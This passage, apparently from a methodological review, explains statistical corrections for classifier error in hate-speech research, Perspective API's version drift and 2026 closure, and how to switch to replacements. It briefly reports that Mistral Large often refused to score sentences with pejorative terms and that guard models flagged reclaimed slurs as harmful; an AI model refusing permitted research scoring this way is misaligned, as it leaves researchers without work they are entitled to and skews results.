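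Suppose the model predicts 0.14 for every flagged post, annotators label one in 20, and 20% are actually hateful. An unlabelled post keeps the value 0.14. A labelled post gets 0.14 + 20 × 0.86, or 17.34, if it is hateful, and 0.14 − 20 × 0.14, or −2.66, if it is harmless. Values like 17.34 and −2.66 make no sense for a single post, but the average over all the flagged posts, labelled and unlabelled, is 0.20, the correct share. The researcher then uses the corrected values as the outcome in the regression.

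The method needs no assumptions about the scorer's errors. However, every text must have a known, non-zero chance of being selected for human labelling, so a study that labels only high-scoring posts cannot use it. The model that predicts a post's label must also not be fitted to that label, so Egami and colleagues split the labelled posts into groups and predict each group with a model fitted to the others.

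TeBlunthuis and colleagues instead model the errors. For a post without a human label, their method considers both possible labels:

P(flag) = P(hateful) × P(flag if hateful) + P(harmless) × P(flag if harmless).

These probabilities can depend on variables such as dialect or likes. The method estimates them together with the regression, using the labelled posts to model the scorer's errors. Unlike Egami and colleagues' method, it also works when the score is an explanatory variable, as in a study of whether hateful posts get more likes.

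The new method was the only one of four corrections that worked in all four situations tested, in simulations with classifiers that were 72% to 74% accurate and 100 to 400 human labels. One of the others used only summary error rates and failed when errors varied with another variable. The simulations favour the new method somewhat, because its model of the errors was correct. The correction can fail if dialect affects the scores and the researcher leaves it out of that model. TeBlunthuis and colleagues report that the method worked on the Perspective example with 10,000 labels, far more than in the simulations.

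### Estimates over time and across platforms

A study that runs for years may have labels from only one period. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) examine what a researcher must assume to use those labels for later periods. They estimate the weekly share of toxic comments on hard news on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in 2022.

They first sampled about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, drawing more from some parts of the score range than others, and had five crowd workers label each comment. From these labels they estimated a calibration curve, which gives the share of comments at each score that were toxic. Perspective's scores were too high throughout. Fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 were toxic, so adding up raw scores overstated toxicity by a wide margin.

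For later weeks, they tried two assumptions. The first is that the calibration curve stays the same, so a comment scoring 0.8 is as likely to be toxic as before. The second is that the score distributions of toxic and harmless comments each stay the same, while the proportion of toxic comments changes. The prevalence correction above relies on a version of the second assumption, since it holds recall and the false positive rate fixed.

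The estimated share of hateful posts can depend heavily on which assumption is used. Suppose the flagged share in the running example rises from 3.83% to 5%. If recall and the false positive rate have not changed, 2.2% of posts are now hateful. If flagged and unflagged posts are each as likely to be hateful as before, 0.87% of posts are hateful. If the flagged share instead falls to 3%, the first assumption gives a negative number and the second gives 0.58%.

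Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming stable score distributions | Estimate assuming a stable calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33% | 98% | 33% |

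A wrong assumption causes less error in the estimate when the classifier is strong, but the estimate is nearly worthless if the classifier is weak. Perspective is closer to weak on HateXplain and SBIC, where its AUC was about 0.75.

In the 2022 data, the estimated share of toxic comments averaged 12.9% on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. Towards the end of the year, whether Twitter appeared more toxic than Reddit depended on which of the two assumptions was used. The ordinary confidence intervals were narrow and did not reflect this uncertainty.

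Wu and Resnick lean towards assuming a stable calibration curve for toxicity, because readers judge a comment by its words. After Perspective's scores dropped in May 2022, they rescored the old labelled comments and fitted a new curve. The estimates under this assumption hardly changed. Under the other assumption, the estimates fell sharply, although users had probably not become more polite so suddenly.

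Neither assumption is safe across platforms. A comment that scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on Reddit or Twitter, so each platform needs its own labels. Wu and Resnick also suggest repeating the analysis with an independent classifier and preferring the assumption that gives similar estimates with both classifiers. Detoxify is too closely related to Perspective to serve as the independent classifier. Labelling a few hundred comments from a later period tests the assumption more directly.

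### Tests on toxicity and hate speech

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets, using labels from language models rather than Perspective's scores. On a toxicity dataset of 500 texts, the model's labels were 57% accurate, and the share of toxic texts estimated from them was off by 35 percentage points. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its 95% intervals covered the true share 94.8% of the time. On a hate speech dataset with six categories, the correction raised coverage from 17% to 94%.

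The scores themselves contributed very little to this success. The typical error on the toxicity data was 4.9 points with the method and 5.0 with the 100 human labels alone. For hate speech, the errors were 3.6 and 3.7 points, respectively. Correction can keep poor scores from distorting the results, but it doesn't make those scores more informative.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared the two main methods, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference, on four sets of short English or German texts. Design-based supervised learning did better on average, but its performance varied more between datasets.

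Yue and Vance ran a larger test on comments that people had already labelled for toxicity, abuse, hate speech or personal attacks, and on chatbot dialogues. They hid the human labels, revealed the subset each method selected, and checked how often the method's 95% intervals contained the result computed from all the labels. Most of these results were slopes, such as how much toxicity changes with thread length. Their own method, Threadsafe, concentrates the labels on the comments that affect the result most and are hardest to predict.

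| Method | Average coverage with 250 labels | Worst case | Interval width compared with Threadsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 95% | 92% | 1 |
| Design-based supervised learning | 93% | 79% | 1.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 89% | 55% | 1.6 |
| Random human labels alone | 90% | 59% | 2.0 |
| Calibrated scores alone | 21% | 0% | – |

The widths are for 1,000 to 8,000 labels. The random-sampling methods did badly where a few comments in short threads largely determined the result, because a small sample contains hardly any of those comments. The problem comes more from small samples than from the formulas, and these methods' average coverage was 94% with 1,000 or more labels. Yue and Vance chose Threadsafe's settings on the same collections, but with different scorers, so its lead may be smaller on new data.

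The intervals computed from calibrated scores became less reliable with more labels, and with 8,000 labels they contained the true result only 5% of the time. A single calibration curve can give the right total for a collection and still be wrong for every group within it. More labels then narrow the interval around a wrong estimate of the difference between groups. A researcher comparing dialects therefore needs a separate curve for each dialect, or one of the methods that add back the difference between human labels and predictions.

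Even with these methods, measuring small effects takes many human labels. With 1,000 labels, Threadsafe's interval for the change in toxicity per reply level was about ±0.54 points, narrow enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. With 8,000 labels, the interval was ±0.16, still too wide to distinguish the raters' decline of 0.12 from no change.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections estimate the result the annotators would have produced if they had labelled everything. If the annotators mistake African American English for abuse, the corrected result will contain the same mistake, and its confidence interval will still look trustworthy. If researchers studying hate speech ask annotators about rudeness, they will get a good estimate of rudeness, not of hate speech.

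Even random mistakes by annotators matter when hate speech is rare. If annotators miss 10% of hateful posts and wrongly mark 2% of harmless ones as hateful, a true share of 0.7% leads to a corrected estimate of about 2.6%, and labeling more posts does not remove the error. Taking the majority of three annotators would lower the estimate to 0.8% if their mistakes were independent, but they often are not.

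The way researchers collect labels can also change a finding. Yue and Vance found that replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to harmless ones when the majority of all raters decided each label, but 1.63 times as likely with one rater per comment. On a smaller set of comments, the figure was 2.48 when raters saw each comment alone and 3.36 when they also saw the comment it answered. Researchers can't use a statistical correction to decide between these figures, because each is correct for its own way of labelling.

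Some platforms now have language models label the sample too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which a model labels random samples of what users see and is checked against labels reviewed by experts. The paper reports that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review alone. But checking the model's accuracy does not correct the estimate unless researchers also use the expert labels to subtract the model's error. If the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, for example, a true share of 0.7% would be estimated at about 1.7% without that correction.

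## Version changes, the closure of Perspective and the choice of a replacement

Jigsaw retrained Perspective's models without publishing version numbers, so a text scored in 2020 could get a very different score in 2023. Researchers can detect such changes by scoring old texts again, but only until Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. After that, anyone continuing a study will need another tool.

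### The same text in two different years

Developers have good reason to retrain a toxicity model, because slurs and coded terms change and known biases need correcting. But Perspective's users could not request an older model, and the API's response did not show which version had produced a score. Jigsaw announced some changes in an online group, where it also warned that scores might change without notice.

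Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how changes to Perspective affected published results in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web sentences split into prompts and continuations, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020.

| | Published scores | Scores in February 2023 |
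|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Full sentences at 0.75 or above | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but its own counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts lost the toxic label, and 232 gained it.

The largest changes look like corrections. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The score for a prompt containing the word "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. This pattern would be consistent with English being switched to the multilingual model, which processes pieces of words, but the scores alone can't confirm that. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show that the newer version was more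 accurate overall.

Scores for ordinary text may have fallen less, because RealToxicityPrompts has a far higher share of high-scoring text than the web does. About 47% of its toxic prompts lost the label, and 0.3% of the others gained it. If 2% of ordinary sentences had counted as toxic in 2020, the same rates would leave about 1.35%, a fall of a third. A researcher who scored a forum's latest posts in 2020 and its latest posts in 2023 could still report a large drop in toxicity even if the forum had not changed.

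The size of the change also depended on the attribute. Pozzobon and colleagues calculated how far scores would have to move, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. This average was 0.189 for Threat and 0.153 for Severe Toxicity, but 0.097 for Toxicity. A correction for one attribute therefore doesn't carry over to another.

### Rankings that changed with the version

HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models, scored each model's output when it added the model and kept the result. By April 2023, about six months after its launch, it covered 37 models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output with the then-current version of Perspective. The share of continuations that count as toxic, which is HELM's main toxicity measure, changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank on it. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where lower places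 are more toxic.

That twelve-place jump came from a fall in the toxic share from 10.7% to 9.0%. HELM used five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, so each share has a sampling margin of error of at least 0.8 percentage points. Many models ranked next to each other were never clearly separated, and the ranking would have been fragile even with a fixed version of Perspective. The least toxic models stayed near the top, and most of them came from Cohere, whose research lab ran the study.

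Mixing scores from different versions can also favour one method over another. The late-2022 paper that introduced UDDIA, a detoxification method, compared it with older methods using scores for them copied from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything together, UDDIA's average worst score over 25 continuations fell from 0.332 to 0.236, but it looked more toxic relative to the older methods than it had in the original comparison. Part of its published advantage probably came from being scored with a more lenient version of Perspective.

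Other studies scored new continuations but kept the 2020 labels for the prompts. Nearly half of the "toxic" prompts would no longer count as toxic if rescored, and milder prompts tend to get milder continuations. Models therefore look safer after toxic prompts than they would if the same version had scored both prompts and continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all available texts before any comparison, but this will be possible only until Perspective closes at the end of 2026.

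### Jigsaw's closure notice

Jigsaw says it decided to close Perspective because advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and because its mission has shifted to other problems. It accepted requests for access and for higher quotas until February 2026. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It mentions that tools inspired by Perspective exist but does not recommend one.

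A researcher who did not have access by February therefore needs a colleague who did. At one request per second, scoring 10,000 texts takes less than three hours, so even researchers who start late can save the scores for a labelled sample.

### An archive of 5.9 million scores

For their paper on the closure, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets and benchmarks between 22 May and 28 August 2026. Perspective returned scores for 5,897,618 of about 6.16 million texts. Most of the texts it failed to score were in languages it does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Their archive holds scores for all six production attributes, the time of each request and an identifier for each text, but not the texts themselves.

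Researchers can match the identifiers to the original datasets, many of which have human labels. They can then calculate Perspective's precision and recall at any threshold, or run a new tool on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. The archive includes Civil Comments, HateXplain, HatEval, the Davidson tweets and about 500,000 tweets from *HateDay*. It also includes RealToxicityPrompts, which now has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026, so researchers can measure how the model's scores changed over six years.

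The archive can't provide scores for new posts or scores from older versions of Perspective. Researchers can't use it to check a 2021 study whose authors did not save their scores, because the 2026 model may differ from the one used in the study. Some texts will also be hard to obtain, since several datasets distribute only post identifiers and users delete posts. Someone could train a model to imitate the archived scores, but it would copy Perspective's mistakes and add its own.

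### Was Perspective ever fit for its role?

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective was never fit for the central role it came to play in research. They sorted the 241 papers they found by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| System to test or compare with others | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training text | 29 |
| Subject of criticism | 18 |

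These counts probably understate its use in the social sciences. Half the records in the search came from a library of computational linguistics papers, and tracing citations of datasets found 12 papers the search had missed.

Besides citing error rates, they argue that researchers adopted Perspective because it was free, fast and backed by Google, before anyone had established what its scores measured. Once the main benchmarks used it, later studies had to use it too for their results to be comparable. Tests on toxicity datasets didn't establish what the scores measured, because the labels usually followed the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. In those cases, good agreement showed that the model had learned the scheme, not that the scheme captured toxicity. Nobody outside Jigsaw could determine what caused the errors, either. For example, they cite a study in which an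 abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

The argument is convincing where researchers used Perspective as the standard for hate speech, or used it both to filter a model's training data and to evaluate the model. It is weaker for modest uses that researchers checked themselves. Saveski and colleagues had new raters label tweets from their study, and Perspective's scores ranked those tweets fairly well. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that most classifiers of the period ignored context, and that Perspective beat academic models on real tweets. A researcher who rejected Perspective in 2019 would have had few better options.

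Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* mentions evaluations, training data and benchmarks, and Jigsaw also released a dataset whose raters could see the previous comment. Closed competitors have no comparable record, so a shorter list of known faults is not evidence that a replacement would be more accurate.

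### The main replacements

| Replacement | Output | Definition it applies | Can a researcher keep one version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Scores | Jigsaw's, learned from its public datasets | Yes |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Scores in 13 categories, including hate and harassment | OpenAI's | Not under its usual name, which always points to the latest model |
| Open-weight guard models, such as Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma | A verdict with a category, or a probability | A written policy | Yes, with the policy text |
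| General language models | Whatever the prompt asks for | The researcher's | Yes for open-weight models; for others it depends on the provider |

Detoxify is the closest replacement for Perspective, so it is useful for continuing a series of toxicity measurements but a poor choice for avoiding Perspective's errors. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

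OpenAI's service is free, as Perspective was, and Hartmann and colleagues object that it recreates the dependence on one company. But the service's definition of hate requires a target such as a race, religion or sexual orientation, so it is closer to hate speech than Perspective's Toxicity is.

Guard models are language models trained to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. Researchers can download them and keep using the same files for years. WildGuard, however, was built to check conversations between people and chatbots. It reports whether a request is harmful, a label that fits tweets poorly because they usually aren't requests to a chatbot.

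General language models can apply the same written definition that human annotators received. Forum operators are also moving to these models. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, advise users of its Perspective plugin to switch to a plugin that uses them.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier both fixes its version and states clearly what it measures. This is less of a problem for a single study, because a researcher can save an open-weight model together with a detailed prompt. For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models, with human labels where possible.

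### Comparisons on the same texts

The direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so they are better evidence about the kinds of error to expect than about which product is best now.

*HateBench* (2025) tested hate speech detectors on machine-written texts that people had labelled. TweetHate, an open classifier, had the highest F1, 0.864, and OpenAI's moderation service came second with 0.852. OpenAI's service did best on text from GPT-3.5, the kind of text it was designed to check, so its result may not hold for posts by people. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit of five services, OpenAI's service also beat Perspective on three of the four datasets.

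The 300 posts with slurs that Chance and Chang used are a much harder test. WildGuard treated every reclaimed use as harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave reclaimed and derogatory posts largely the same hazard category. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed by majority vote, and only two systems, GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service with added definitions in the prompt, were more accurate than calling every post reclaimed. The moderation service's result is doubtful because the paper also reports written explanations from it, although the service returns only scores.

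Chance and Chang also tested whether a better prompt would help. Stating in ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64, still below the 0.74 it would get by calling every post reclaimed. The added sentence lowered ShieldGemma's scores for derogatory posts too, though only about half as much as for reclaimed ones. Definitions improved GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 worse, so a prompt that works with one model needs to be tested again with another.

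Information about the author could help with reclaimed slurs, but it could also introduce bias. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that markers of a speaker's identity could change whether a language model classified a text as hateful. How often this happened varied by ethnicity, and it happened less with larger models.

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes measured how far moderation systems disagree. They built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining the names of groups with hostile phrases and calls to action. The sentences scored an average of 0.943 on Mistral's moderation service, 0.569 on GPT-4o and 0.514 on Perspective. Scores also differed for positive statements without slurs, which averaged about 0.1 on Perspective and Mistral's service and below 0.02 on most of the other systems.

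Part of this disagreement is only a difference in scale. Mistral's service flagged texts scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flagged those above about 0.40, so a score of 0.5 led to a flag only from OpenAI's. Two systems with very different average scores could still rank the sentences in the same order.

Rescaling can't fix other disagreements. When a sentence praised Black people but used a slur for them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored it 0.855 or higher, while OpenAI's service scored it 0.142 or lower. The general language models also switched from "not hateful" to "hateful" at different scores for different groups, so a single threshold on their scores would not reproduce their yes-or-no answers.

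Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems with human judgements, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work. Their first test did not include human judgements.

This evidence doesn't show that any one replacement is best overall. On ordinary tweets, where false alarms matter most, the strongest evidence is still the test by Tonneau and colleagues, in which GPT-5.1 found much of the hate speech but with very low precision. A newer model may do better, but a researcher would have to test it on posts from the collection under study.

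### How to switch

Moderation API, a company that offers a replacement, tells Perspective users to reuse their existing thresholds because both services return scores from 0 to 1. This is bad advice for research because the same score can mean different things on the two scales. The company does also offer to check its scores against a customer's old data.

The safer way is to score one human-labelled sample from the researcher's own collection with both tools. Here is an invented result, weighted to represent 10,000 posts, of which 500 are hateful.

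| Tool and threshold | Flagged | Hateful among those flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 0.7 | 600 | 300 | 50% | 60% |
| New tool, 0.7 | 250 | 200 | 80% | 40% |
| New tool, 0.5 | 400 | 300 | 75% | 60% |
| New tool, 0.3 | 600 | 360 | 60% | 72% |

Keeping the threshold at 0.7 with the new tool would make hate speech appear to fall immediately by more than half. A threshold of 0.5 keeps recall the same, and 0.3 keeps the number of flags the same. No threshold does both, because the new tool ranks the posts better than Perspective does. A researcher who wants to continue a count of flagged posts could choose 0.3, while one starting a new study should ignore Perspective's results and choose a threshold that suits the study.

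Two tools can flag the same number of posts without flagging the same posts. Suppose Perspective flags 600 posts, 360 about one group and 240 about another, while the new tool flags 300 about each. Switching tools would erase the difference between the groups without changing the total. Researchers therefore need to compare the tools within every group and period that the study reports.

Because both tools score the same posts, the confidence interval for matched pairs applies. If only the new tool catches 40 of the 200 hateful posts in a sample, and only Perspective catches another 20, the new tool's recall is 10 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points.

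For a study that runs over several years, the best solution is to rescore all the old posts with the new tool, because Perspective can't score posts from 2027. The whole series then comes from one tool, and the researcher can publish the old Perspective series next to it. Human labels from the first and last years would show whether the new tool is as accurate on old slang as on recent slang.

If the old texts are gone, the series has a break, and the write-up should show it. Suppose Perspective flags 6% of the posts from December 2026, the new tool flags 2.5% of the same posts, and in January the new tool flags 3%. The share of posts flagged by the new tool has risen from 2.5% to 3%, but a single line joining the two tools' results would show a fall from 6% to 3%. A graph with a separate line for each tool, both covering December, avoids this error. Multiplying the January figure by 6 /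 2.5 gives 7.2% on Perspective's scale, but this conversion holds only if the ratio between the tools stays constant, which it won't if the mix of posts changes.

Older Perspective scores may also contain breaks. A researcher who saved scores from 2021 can rescore some of the same texts before the closure and compare the two sets of scores. After the closure, a researcher can run the new tool on an archived dataset that resembles their collection, but this only shows how the tool compares with the 2026 version of Perspective.

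Besides the date of scoring and the threshold, the methods section should give the exact model version and the full prompt, because changing a prompt can alter the results as much as changing the model. It should also report how many texts the model refused to score. In the test by Fasching and Lelkes, Mistral Large often refused sentences with pejorative terms, and dropping such texts would remove many of the posts that a hate speech study is meant to find.

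Pozzobon and colleagues advise people who maintain benchmarks to rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model, and to rescore all the earlier models if those scores change. Researchers who score posts every month can likewise rescore a fixed set of posts each time, and rescore all the earlier months if those scores change.
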